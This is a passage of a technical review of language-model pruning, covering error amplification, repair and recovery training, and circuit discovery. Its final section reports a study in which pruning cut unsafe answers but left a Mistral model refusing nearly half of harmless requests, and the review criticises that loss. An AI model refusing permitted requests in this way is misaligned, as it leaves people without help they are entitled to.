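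The gap also appears when pruning removes individual weights. In experiments by He and colleagues, removing half the weights from Qwen2.5-7B with Wanda caused only mild losses on HellaSwag but severe ones on GSM8K, especially with the 2:4 pattern.

To explain the gap, they followed a pruning error through the last steps of the model. The final hidden vector h is multiplied by a matrix to give one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which turns the logits z into probabilities p. If pruning changes h by Δh, the deviation in direction is approximately:

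```
1 − cos(h, h + Δh)  ≈  ‖Δh⊥‖² / (2‖h‖²)
```

Δh⊥ is the part of the change perpendicular to h. If it is a tenth as long as h, the deviation is 0.005. The same formula holds for the logits. When He and colleagues removed single attention or MLP parts from Qwen2.5-7B, deviations in the hidden vectors and the logits stayed small, except at the first and last layers.

The probabilities changed much more. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and pruning lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the second by 1:

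```
                          token A    token B    token C    deviation
logits, dense               10          9          5
logits, pruned               9         10          5          0.005
probabilities, dense        0.73       0.27      0.005
probabilities, pruned       0.27       0.73      0.005        0.35
```

A deviation of 0.005 in the logits becomes 0.35 in the probabilities, about 70 times as much. For small changes, the general rule is:

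```
1 − cos(p, p + Δp)  ≈  Var_r(Δz) / (2T²),     where r_i = p_i² / ‖p‖²
```

T is the temperature, which controls how random the output is and is usually 1. Var_r is the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted towards the most probable tokens. Only uneven changes matter, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

Softmax amplifies the measured deviation, as He and colleagues say, but it never changes the order of the tokens. In the example, token B already had a higher logit than token A, so a model that always picks the most likely token would have picked the wrong one even without the amplification. The cosine between the logits looked reassuring because it depends mostly on their overall size, while the choice of token depends on small differences among the highest logits.

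Pruning errors carry forward as a model generates text. At the first step, the dense and pruned models read the same prompt, and He and colleagues found the two models' outputs still fairly similar. From the second step on, the outputs diverged sharply. Once the pruned model writes a different token, that token becomes part of its input. Its attention layers also draw on stored information about earlier tokens, which already contains errors.

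A small error rate per token can ruin a long answer. If a model has a 99.9% chance of writing each token acceptably and never recovers from a mistake, it writes 100 tokens without a mistake about 90% of the time, 1,000 tokens 37% of the time and 8,000 tokens 0.03% of the time. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so these figures are too low, but they help explain why accuracy drops on long competition problems before short ones.

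A multiple-choice test avoids most of this. The evaluator reads the model's probabilities once, straight after the prompt, and compares only the listed answers. The model is marked correct if the right option is more probable than the other three, even if an unrelated word has become the most likely next token. In experiments by He and colleagues, tokens such as "A" and "B" usually had low probabilities in both the original and pruned models, and pruning often left their ranking unchanged. One pruned Qwen model performed comparably to the original on such tests but answered a simple word problem with a string of random characters and numbers.

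But accumulated errors cannot be the whole explanation, because some abilities fail on the first token. Shrestha and colleagues gave models sums with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked whether the correct digit was the most likely next token. Removing a quarter of the layers from Qwen2.5-7B cut its accuracy from 96% to 37%, and roughly halved its accuracy at supplying one missing closing bracket. Pruning had damaged the arithmetic itself. The same happened in another example from the study, where a pruned model set up a word problem correctly but then multiplied 32 by 6 to get 364.

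## Repairing and retraining the weights that remain

Engineers usually repair a heavily pruned model, sometimes by adjusting a few constants and sometimes by retraining every remaining weight on billions of tokens. The more the weights change, the harder it is to tell whether a good score comes from the choice of subnetwork or from the repair. Researchers can measure the two effects separately by comparing several masks under the same repair and several repairs of the same mask.

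### Corrections without training

The mildest repair leaves the remaining weights unchanged and replaces each removed neuron with a constant, usually its average output. If that constant is c and the neuron's outgoing weights are W_j, the next layer's bias b becomes b + c·W_j. FLAP, the channel-removal method, makes this kind of correction.

A constant cannot follow a neuron whose output varies. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, also replaces removed neurons with linear functions of the neurons that remain. Suppose a removed neuron has an outgoing weight of 0.5, and its output rises and falls with the output k of a neuron that stays:

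```
                                   k = 0     k = 4
removed neuron's output            1         3
its contribution to the next layer 0.5       1.5
constant replacement               1.0       1.0
linear replacement, 0.5 + 0.25k    0.5       1.5
```

The linear version adds 0.5 to the bias and 0.25 to the remaining neuron's outgoing weight, so it needs no extra computation. SparseGPT's compensation uses the same kind of overlap between inputs.

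Asiaee removed neurons from the last MLP of a small image classifier, DeiT-Tiny, and fine-tuned every version in the same way. All of them ended within 0.7 points of the original 84.62% accuracy, including those with randomly chosen neurons. Fine-tuning had made the choice of neurons almost irrelevant, although this was an easy test because only one MLP was pruned.

Accuracy after fine-tuning can therefore be high even when the choice of which neurons to keep is arbitrary. In some networks, multiplying a neuron's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes, but it multiplies the variance of that output by 100. Asiaee rescaled neurons this way and applied a method that removes those with the lowest variance. The sets of neurons it kept in functionally identical networks had a Jaccard similarity of 0.35, when chance would give about 0.33. Multiplying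 each neuron's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights solved the problem.

*COEC* (Yu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) changes all the remaining weights in the matrices that lose columns, still without training. A weight matrix responds to certain directions in its input and maps each one to a direction in its output. COEC rotates both sets of directions and rescales the strength of each pair so that the smaller matrix's outputs are as close as possible to the original's on 128 passages of text. Refitting the weights freely would match those passages better, but tends to overfit such a small sample.

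COEC was tested on columns chosen by three methods. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text with 30% of the columns removed. RCPU, an earlier method, rotates only the output directions and applies one overall scale.

| Columns chosen by | Repair | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, adapted to columns | None | 14.35 | 13.90 |
| Wanda, adapted to columns | COEC | 10.89 | 9.64 |
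| FLAP | Constant | 11.89 | 6.85 |
| FLAP | COEC | 10.86 | 6.71 |
| RCPU | RCPU | 11.57 | 7.03 |
| RCPU | COEC | 10.91 | 6.74 |

On the Llama model, COEC brought all three choices of columns to nearly the same perplexity. On the Qwen model, the choice of columns mattered more than the repair, since FLAP's columns with a simple constant did much better than Wanda's columns with COEC.

The calibration passages also came from Wikipedia, which may make these perplexities look better than they would otherwise. Accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests improved less, from 47.4% to 48.9% for Llama-3.1-8B when Wanda was used to select the columns. COEC can also reduce accuracy when pruning is light. When FLAP was used to remove 20% of the same model's columns, accuracy was 53.4% with the constant and 48.4% with COEC.

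Whole layers can also be replaced. In *Ghosted Layers*, Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) insert a linear map where layers were removed, to bring the hidden vectors closer to what the next surviving layer would normally receive. They calculate the map directly from a small calibration set, and in most settings it beat earlier training-free repairs. The result is no longer strictly a subnetwork, because the map was not in the original model. For vectors of 4,096 entries, a full matrix has about 17 million numbers, compared with 218 million weights in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

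### Recovery training

Recovery training updates the pruned model on ordinary text. It can change all the surviving weights, or train far fewer parameters to save memory. LoRA, for example, trains small added matrices. SEFT trains a limited set of individual weights and can restore removed weights while removing others.

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on LLaMA-2-7B, training each on about 67 million tokens of web text. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where the dense model scores 5.47.

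| Pruning and recovery | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, no recovery | 6,477 | 9,558 | 124,000 |
| Wanda, then LoRA | 43.67 | 75.52 | 249.6 |
| Wanda, then all surviving weights | 31.27 | 69.45 | 195.75 |
| Wanda, then SEFT | 38.71 | 79.49 | 160.3 |
| SparseGPT, then SEFT | 30.67 | 50.81 | 92.45 |

A little training recovered models that one-shot pruning had ruined, but the result still depended on the subnetwork that training started from. Although SEFT can revise the mask, it did better starting from SparseGPT's subnetwork than from Wanda's at every sparsity. Some of that advantage may come from SparseGPT's adjustments to the weights it keeps.

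Perplexity can also recover while the model still writes badly. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that pruned Llama models produced more repetitive text than the original even after fine-tuning on instructions, whether pruning had made them narrower or shallower. Each time a model repeats a phrase, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. As a remedy, the paper proposes guiding training at the level of individual tokens. Eliminating repetition may not be enough, however, since it did not restore reasoning in the models that Wang and colleagues pruned.

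Adding capacity during recovery training seems to help. In *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026), this gave better generation scores than comparable recovery methods on every model and at every pruning level tested.

### Choosing the mask during training

Recovery training normally starts after a one-shot method has chosen the mask. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, introduced ELSA, which develops the mask and the weights together. ELSA keeps two versions of the weights. The first, x, can take any values, and the second, z, must contain the required number of zeros. A third list, u, accumulates the difference between them. Each round has three steps:

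1. Train x on text, with a penalty that pulls it towards z − u.
2. Add u to x, keep the most important entries of the result and set the rest to zero. This becomes the new z.
3. Add x − z to u.

ELSA calculates an entry's importance by multiplying its squared value by an estimate of how sensitive the model's loss is to that entry. If a weight is 0.3 in x but zero in z, u rises from 0 to 0.3, which pulls the weight towards −0.3 in the next round. If training on the text keeps the weight at 0.3 despite this pull, x + u becomes 0.6, so ELSA is more likely to return the weight to the mask.

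At 90% sparsity, Lee and colleagues reported a perplexity of 26.97 for LLaMA-2-7B pruned with ELSA, compared with 42.40 for Wanda followed by full retraining. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better-trained baseline, most of the gap disappeared: ELSA scored 27.98 and Wanda 31.27. ELSA's advantage was much clearer at 99% sparsity, where it scored 55.58 and Wanda 195.75.

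ELSA needs a lot of memory because its extra lists are as large as the model. ETAPS, the method that Randrianantenaina and colleagues propose, avoids most of this by pruning gradually and training only a few weights:

1. Run sample text through the dense model and record the average absolute gradient of every weight.
2. Multiply each surviving weight's magnitude by its average gradient, rank the results across the whole model, and permanently remove the lowest.
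3. Choose a small set of surviving weights with large gradients and train only those, while recording the gradients of all survivors.
4. Go back to step 2, keeping the trained weights that survive and filling any vacant places in the trainable set.

Taking absolute values before averaging is important because a weight's gradients can point in opposite directions on different batches and cancel out. For a target of 90% sparsity, the sparsity after stage i of 32 is:

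```
S_i  =  0.9 × [1 − (1 − i/32)³]
```

This gives a sparsity of 8% after the first stage, 52% after the eighth and 79% after the sixteenth. Later stages remove fewer weights and train for longer, so the model reaches 79% sparsity within the first quarter of training. Removing the same amount at each stage instead raised LLaMA-2-7B's final perplexity from 20.98 to 29.64.

The next table shows what happened when Randrianantenaina and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time on LLaMA-2-7B.

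| Version | 50% sparsity | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ETAPS | 6.66 | 10.99 | 20.98 |
| All pruning in one step | 6.54 | 11.47 | 34.17 |
| Weights scored by magnitude alone | 6.71 | 12.06 | 32.64 |
| No training of the surviving weights | 8.31 | 22.52 | 463.2 |

At 50% sparsity, neither the score nor the gradual schedule made much difference. At 90%, both mattered, but training the remaining weights mattered far more. Pruning in four stages gave most of the benefit of a gradual schedule, with a perplexity of 22.04.

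Yet this training leaves most of the surviving weights at their pretrained values. LLaMA-2-7B keeps about 648 million weights at 90% sparsity, and ETAPS can have changed at most about 72 million of them, or 11%. The benefit of choosing which weights to keep is hard to separate from the benefit of changing their values, because each round of training also affects which weights ETAPS removes next. Restoring the pretrained values under the final mask would test the choice of weights more directly.

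On Wikipedia text, ETAPS had lower perplexity than ELSA at every sparsity tested from 50% to 90%, for all six models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

| Model | Dense | ETAPS, 50% | ETAPS, 70% | ETAPS, 90% | ELSA, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.60 | 30.79 | 42.85 | 79.84 | 95.92 |
| OPT-1.3B | 14.61 | 14.84 | 20.26 | 54.64 | 60.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.71 | 10.33 | 15.67 | 34.74 | 41.94 |
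| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 10.14 | 17.12 | 36.01 | 49.58 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.47 | 6.66 | 10.99 | 20.98 | 27.98 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.88 | 5.92 | 9.37 | 17.50 | 30.19 |

ETAPS's largest improvement over ELSA, 42%, was on LLaMA-2-13B, the only one of these models for which Randrianantenaina and colleagues copied ELSA's results instead of running it themselves. On the others, the improvement was at most about 30%. Each result also comes from a single run. The savings in compute and memory are clearer. On LLaMA-2-7B, ETAPS used about half as many GPU-hours as ELSA and a fifth of the memory for weights and training state.

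Both methods still degrade the model badly at 90% sparsity. Under ETAPS, LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity nearly quadrupled and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 60.2% to 38.8%. ELSA scored 38.4%, so ETAPS's much better perplexity brought almost no gain in accuracy on this model. Models wrecked by one-shot pruning scored 32% to 33% on the same tests.

A smaller dense model can be a better choice than a pruned larger one. At 90% sparsity, LLaMA-2-70B keeps about 6.8 billion of its prunable weights, slightly more than the 6.5 billion in a dense LLaMA-2-7B. The pruned model's perplexity under ETAPS was 11.69, more than twice the dense model's 5.47. LLaMA-2-13B at 50% sparsity, with 6.3 billion weights left, came much closer at 5.92.

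### Subnetworks as starting points for small models

A subnetwork can also serve as the starting point for pretraining a new small model. In *Where to Begin*, Krishnakumar, Sukthanker and colleagues (2025) cut small models out of Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B. They used an evolutionary search to choose the number of layers, the size of the vectors, the number and size of the attention heads, and the width of the MLPs. In each round, they kept the candidates with the lowest perplexity, altered some, combined others and added new random ones. With the same search time, the evolutionary search worked better than choosing by importance scores.

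They tried four search spaces. In the *coarse* spaces, a subnetwork with eight heads always takes the first eight, while the *fine-grained* spaces allow any eight. Either kind can use the same dimensions in every layer or let them vary. After brief training, the best starting point at about 400 million parameters came from the fine-grained space with uniform layers. At 1 billion it came from the coarse space with varying layers, and at 2.8 billion from the coarse space with uniform layers.

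At the largest size, the winning method searched only for a good shape and filled it with whichever trained weights came first, without choosing individual heads or neurons. The choice of units may still matter, since a search of at most 100 rounds covers very little of the fine-grained spaces, which are vastly larger.

Krishnakumar and colleagues then trained the best subnetworks on 10 billion tokens of web text. They compared the perplexity of each with that of two networks that started from random weights, one with the same shape and one with a standard Pythia design of similar size.

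| Size and source | Inherited weights | Same shape, random weights | Standard design, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion, from Pythia-6.9B | 23.66 | 26.20 | 25.29 |
| 0.4 billion, from Pythia-12B | 27.33 | 29.57 | 25.29 |
| 1 billion, from Pythia-6.9B | 17.77 | 21.84 | 20.11 |
| 1 billion, from Pythia-12B | 20.77 | 21.21 | 20.11 |
| 2.8 billion, from Pythia-6.9B | 10.99 | 13.75 | 14.54 |
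| 2.8 billion, from Pythia-12B | 11.71 | 13.26 | 14.54 |

Subnetworks that started from inherited weights always beat those of the same shape that started from random weights. But the two smaller models cut from Pythia-12B did worse than standard designs trained from scratch. The search had found poor shapes at those sizes, and the inherited weights did not fully make up for this. Only the subnetworks cut from Pythia-6.9B beat the standard designs at every size, although Krishnakumar and colleagues say that all their subnetworks did.

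Their best-known result is that the largest subnetwork needed 9.2 times fewer tokens to match the standard design, while the smaller sizes needed 2.09 and 1.53 times fewer. These savings don't count the training of the original Pythia model. The standard 2.8-billion-parameter design had trained on fewer than four tokens per parameter, so the comparison measures a head start early in training. In the *Small LLMs* experiments, most of a similar head start disappeared once the networks trained from scratch had seen as much text in total as the pruned ones.

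The dense model can also help during training, through distillation. Ordinary training rewards the small model only for predicting the token that actually comes next. After "So long and thanks for", it would learn from "all" alone. Distillation also trains it to copy the dense model's probabilities for other tokens, such as "the". Krishnakumar and colleagues used a weighted sum of the two losses:

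```
loss  =  0.2 × next-token loss  +  0.8 × Σ p_dense · log(p_dense / p_small)
```

The sum covers the 1,024 tokens selected for comparison at each position. Training this way lowered the 1-billion-parameter subnetwork's perplexity from 17.77 to 14.20, but its average accuracy on 13 tests rose only from 43.7% to 43.8%. At 400 million parameters, perplexity fell from 23.66 to 18.59 and accuracy from 39.3% to 39.1%. In a shorter run, the smallest subnetwork learned as well with Pythia-1B as its teacher as with the larger Pythia-6.9B.

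### When a retrained subnetwork is still evidence

A pruned network's good score after retraining is evidence that it inherited ability from the original network if the same training could not have produced that score from random weights. ETAPS meets this condition because it retrains LLaMA-2-7B on only 67 million tokens, about one for every ten surviving weights, which is far too few to learn a language from scratch. The evidence weakens as retraining gets longer, and after billions of tokens it requires a comparison with a randomly initialised network of the same shape.

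Even when a pruned network benefits from the weights it inherited, the pruning method may not have chosen them well, because another part of the same trained network might have recovered just as far. To test the choice, researchers need to give the same retraining to a random control, such as a mask shuffled within layers. Asiaee's randomly chosen neurons recovered as well as those the pruning method selected. *Where to Begin* replaced the inherited weights with random values but did not test a random selection of the trained weights.

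The claim that a trained network already contains a good smaller one is stricter still, and testing it directly requires scoring the subnetwork before any repair. At 50% sparsity, Wanda's unrepaired subnetwork of LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 6.92, fairly close to the dense model's 5.47. At 90% sparsity, none of the one-shot methods found a usable subnetwork, but a version of ETAPS that could change at most 20 million weights, about 3% of those left after pruning, reached a perplexity of 20.70. The dense model therefore already contained most of the weights of a much better subnetwork, but a few had to be given new values.

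## Finding the subnetwork behind one behaviour

Researchers also prune models to explain them. They choose one behaviour, remove every component that the behaviour doesn't need, and study how the remaining components, called a circuit, work together. A circuit uses the model's trained weights and can be useless for everything else.

A compressed model must run without the parts that pruning removed. In a circuit experiment, researchers still have the full model, so they can replace a removed component's output with any value that carries no information about the task. This replacement is called ablation, and the choice of value matters a great deal.

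### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of their test sentences. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

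"Interpretability in the Wild" traces the behaviour backwards from the output using path patching. This method runs the model on the original sentence but replaces what one attention head sends along one route with what that head would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If this shrinks the right name's lead over the wrong one, the route matters. The search found 26 heads, which the paper sorts into seven classes.

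| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals that the name is repeated |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | At the second "John", uses that copied information to send the same signal |
| S-inhibition | At the end of the sentence, turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
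| Name mover | Attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the regular name movers are missing |

When the researchers ablated all the name movers together, they were surprised to find that the right name's lead shrank by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to missing heads.

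To test the whole circuit, Wang's group ablated every other head. The circuit kept 87% of the right name's lead. This measures fidelity, which they call faithfulness. A circuit can have high fidelity and still be incomplete, because the model might have two separate mechanisms that can each do the task, and a circuit containing only one of them would pass. To check for this, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. Random removals produced little difference between the two. But a search for the removals that produced the largest difference found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead, which shows that the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

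The 26 heads cannot do the task alone either. The researchers left all the MLPs in place, and the model failed when they ablated every MLP after the first layer.

The circuit helped to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should make it choose the wrong name more often. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

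### Learning a mask for a behaviour

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers now usually learn a mask for it. In December 2025, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, described a method that puts a gate on every attention part, MLP, head and neuron. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the gates are trained:

1. Run the model on a corrupted version of each sentence, which has a different right answer, and record every component's output.
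2. Run the original sentence, mixing each component's output with the recorded one according to its gate.
3. Adjust the gates to lower a loss that rewards both accuracy and closed gates, and repeat.
4. Round every gate to zero or one.

For a gate m, the mixture in step 2 is:

```
output  =  m · original  +  (1 − m) · corrupted
```

An open gate (m = 1) passes on the component's normal output. A closed gate (m = 0) passes on an output that belongs to a different sentence, so the circuit has to find the answer without that component's help. The loss is:

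```
loss  =  (1 − λ) · [ KL + max(0, margin − (z_right − z_wrong)) ]  +  λ · (expected share of gates open)
```

KL measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's, and is zero if they are identical. The next term falls to zero once the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by a set margin. The last term penalises open gates, and λ sets its strength. Suppose there were only 144 gates, one for each head in GPT-2 small, and λ were 0.9. Closing a gate completely would lower the penalty by 0.9/144 = 0.00625, so closing it would be worthwhile if that raised the sum in square brackets by less than 0.0625.

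Ordinary gates might settle at values such as 0.4, and rounding them would change the circuit's behaviour. The method avoids this by drawing each gate at random on every pass, from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training adjusts one number per gate, a, which shifts the odds of the gate being open or closed. With the standard settings, a gate with a = 0 is fully closed in 17% of draws, fully open in 17% and partly open in the rest. With a = 3, it is fully open in 80% and closed in 1%. The final circuit keeps a component if its gate would be at least partly open in more than half of the draws. If an MLP's own gate closes, the circuit loses all its neurons too.

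Haider and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.2-1B, a much newer model with 16 layers, numbered from 0. For the Mary-and-John task, the circuit included 58 of the 512 heads, or 11.3%. Nearly all of them were in layers 8 to 11, 14 and 15, and only two were in the first eight layers. Most MLPs survived, including those in the early layers. Repeating the training from five random starting points gave nearly the same heads.

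The surviving late heads resemble those in GPT-2's circuit, and several attend to the right name and raise its score. The match is less certain for the heads that Haider and colleagues call S-inhibitors. They say these heads suppress the wrong name, which should increase the right name's lead over it, but they also report that the heads reduce that lead.

### Nodes, edges and quick scores

In a circuit diagram, the components are nodes and the connections between them are edges. Removing a node cuts everything it sends, while removing an edge cuts only what one component sends to another, so a head can stop influencing the next layer but still contribute to the output. Edges show where each component sends its output, which Haider's method cannot show, but they far outnumber nodes. In the Pythia family of language models, a model with a total of 54 heads and MLPs has 1,324 edges, and one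 with 408 has 80,581.

The quickest way to score edges is attribution, which estimates the effect of ablating each one from a gradient:

```
score  =  | (e_ablated − e_normal) · ∂L/∂e |
```

Here e is the signal that an edge carries and L is the loss. A few passes through the model score every edge, but each score is calculated as if the rest of the model stayed the same. This underrates components that matter mainly in combination. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) found that attribution missed some of GPT-2's S-inhibition heads at high sparsity, because each contributes little alone. Learned gates are adjusted together, so training them can account for combined effects. Attribution took 4 seconds and training edge gates took 2,921. Using attribution to discard only the lowest-scoring edges before training the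 gates cut the time to 1,579 seconds and kept all four S-inhibition heads.

Haider and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 small. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the circuit prefers the right name.

| Method | Edges removed | Heads removed | MLPs removed | Accuracy | KL from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution (EAP) | 96.7% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% | 2.45 |
| Learned edge gates (Edge Pruning) | 94.8% | 43.1% | 0% | 95.2% | 0.17 |
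| Learned edge and weight masks (DiscoGP) | 98.5% | 59.0% | 0% | 93.1% | 6.69 |
| Learned node gates | 93.7% | 76.4% | 50% | 95.8% | 0.47 |

A circuit can lose 95% of its edges and still use every MLP and more than half the heads. Node pruning is therefore better for getting a short list of parts to study, while edge pruning shows in more detail how the parts connect.

The attribution result looks unusually bad. Gu's group removed 94% of edges with the same method, and the correct name still led by 3.13, close to its lead in the full model. Attribution may be very sensitive to the setup.

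The node-pruned circuit also differs from the one that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. It keeps 34 heads, but none in layer 8, where they found two of the four S-inhibition heads, or in layer 11, where they found one of the two negative name movers. The absence of that negative name mover may partly explain why the correct name leads by 5.01 in the pruned circuit, more than in the full model. This larger lead does not make the circuit a more faithful copy of the model.

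### Checking a circuit against its complement

A circuit that performs well alone has passed a test of sufficiency. To test whether it is also necessary, researchers run its complement, the model with only the circuit removed, and expect it to fail. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes this pair of tests as standard practice. On two multiple-choice benchmarks in that paper, the complements scored 0.1 to 0.2 for fidelity instead of 0, but so did circuits chosen at random, which shows why a random control is useful.

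Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used both controls in an unusually strict test. They briefly trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on strings of paired brackets, then learned a mask that kept the half of its attention heads most useful for predicting brackets. Next they trained the full model on English web text and applied the mask learned on brackets. With only those heads, the model was better at predicting English and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones than it was with the other half or with random halves.

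The mask was chosen before the model had seen any English, so it could not have been fitted to the final tests. The model had apparently reused heads it had developed for brackets. The chosen half still did worse than the full network, especially on word forms rather than sentence structure, so English also depended on the other heads.

### How the extraction changes the circuit

The values that replace removed outputs can change which circuit a search finds. Suppose a head outputs 7 on the Mary sentence and averages 6 on similar sentences with other names. During training, the later layers received about 6 from this head. Setting its output to zero changes their input by 7, although only 1 of that is specific to this sentence. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages. Haider and colleagues used corrupted sentences, partly because they worried that pruning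 with zeros or averages might create a new solution, as in a strong lottery ticket, instead of finding the one the model uses.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, measured how much this matters for ACDC, a method that tests edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. They ran it repeatedly on GPT-2 with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. When they replaced the activations carried by removed edges with activations from corrupted inputs, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run. When they used zeros instead, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, but only 302 appeared in every run. The larger circuits were also slightly less accurate.

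The target a circuit is trained to match also affects which circuit is found. Chen's group trained edge gates from different random starting points. When the circuit had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every token, any two circuits had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.34. When it only had to choose the right name, the similarity fell as low as 0.06, even though accuracy was slightly higher. The group regards the greater agreement as a by-product of the stricter target, but that target is also a reason to trust the result more, because ranking two names correctly is much easier than doing it the way the model does. For example, DiscoGP's circuit in the table above was 93% accurate, but its output probabilities were very unlike the model's.

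The circuit also depends on the sentences used to find it. Using attribution, Chen and colleagues got different circuits by changing only the names in the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on sentence patterns other than the ones used to find them. A circuit found on sentences that name the recipient first had a fidelity score of −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences that name the giver first. The giver-first pattern seems to be easier for such circuits, since all four in that comparison scored higher on it.

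A single task can involve more than one mechanism. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer to resume number sequences that it had seen earlier in its input. Edge pruning found completely distinct circuits for the first and second items after the resumption, which a search that averaged over both items would have merged into one. The model can predict the first item only from a label that identifies the sequence, but it can predict the second from the item before it.

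### Several circuits for the same task

A model can have more than one accurate circuit for the same task, though researchers often speak of "the" circuit. Chen and colleagues trained a mask, then trained another with an added penalty for reusing the first one's edges. On the Mary-and-John task, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that were both 100% accurate with everything else set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%. On eight other tasks, pairs of accurate circuits had similarities of 5% to 11%.

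Their explanation resembles the subset-sum argument for strong lottery tickets. If each edge adds a small amount to the final scores, a large model has so many possible sets of edges that very different sets must add up to nearly the same result. If the right answer also scores well above the others, small differences between these totals don't change which answer scores highest. They prove that, under assumptions like these, several accurate circuits with little overlap exist.

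The circuits seem to share a common core, although Chen and colleagues also argue that there is none. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and the two circuits shared about twice that many despite the penalty. In 20 runs with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, when none would be expected to by chance. Those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate, and three of them alone reached 86.7%.

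The three edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed that head as a negative name mover, which normally works against the right answer. The circuit probably succeeds because the head, with its other inputs set to zero, attends about equally to every word and lowers a name's score each time it appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so John's score falls further. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by counting names, which is the kind of new solution that Haider and colleagues feared.

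Chen's group also tested whether the task can be done without this core. Removing its three edges from the circuits they had already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, about the same as guessing. New searches that could not use those edges found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80%. They did find accurate circuits without the core when they split the sentences by whether the recipient or the giver was named first. But within each subset the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by copying the name in that position, which makes these results weak evidence that the full task can be done without the core.

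Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence that circuits with different edges can share a mechanism. They used a copying task in which the model is given a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying only how common the words were. Circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and had different edges, but the edges specific to one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

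Repeated extractions with equally common words also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that a search finds one of many interchangeable circuits, much as repeated runs of iterative magnitude pruning find different tickets. They also trained small transformers to use two different rules and confirmed that their tests could tell the two mechanisms apart.

They also identify a common flaw in how researchers score circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges the search had removed. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

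The agreement between Haider's five runs on Llama does not contradict these results. Haider's method selects whole components and has to match the model's full output, so fewer alternative circuits can qualify. Haider's group also did not search for alternatives, whereas Chen's group used a penalty to do so. A circuit found once is best treated as one sufficient set of parts, and the parts that recur under different settings are more likely to be the ones the model uses.

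### Unsafe answers, refusal and truthfulness

Si, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to behaviours that matter for safety. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, they hypothesise that models trained to be safe still contain sparse subnetworks that produce harmful answers. They removed about 3% of the weights in three Mistral models, targeting the weights most associated with such answers, and did not retrain the models. Usefulness in the table is a score for general conversation.

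| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

Unsafe answers became much rarer, and the 7-billion-parameter model became far better at resisting attempts to get around its safeguards. Si and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as minimal, but that understates it, because this model now refused almost half of the harmless requests.

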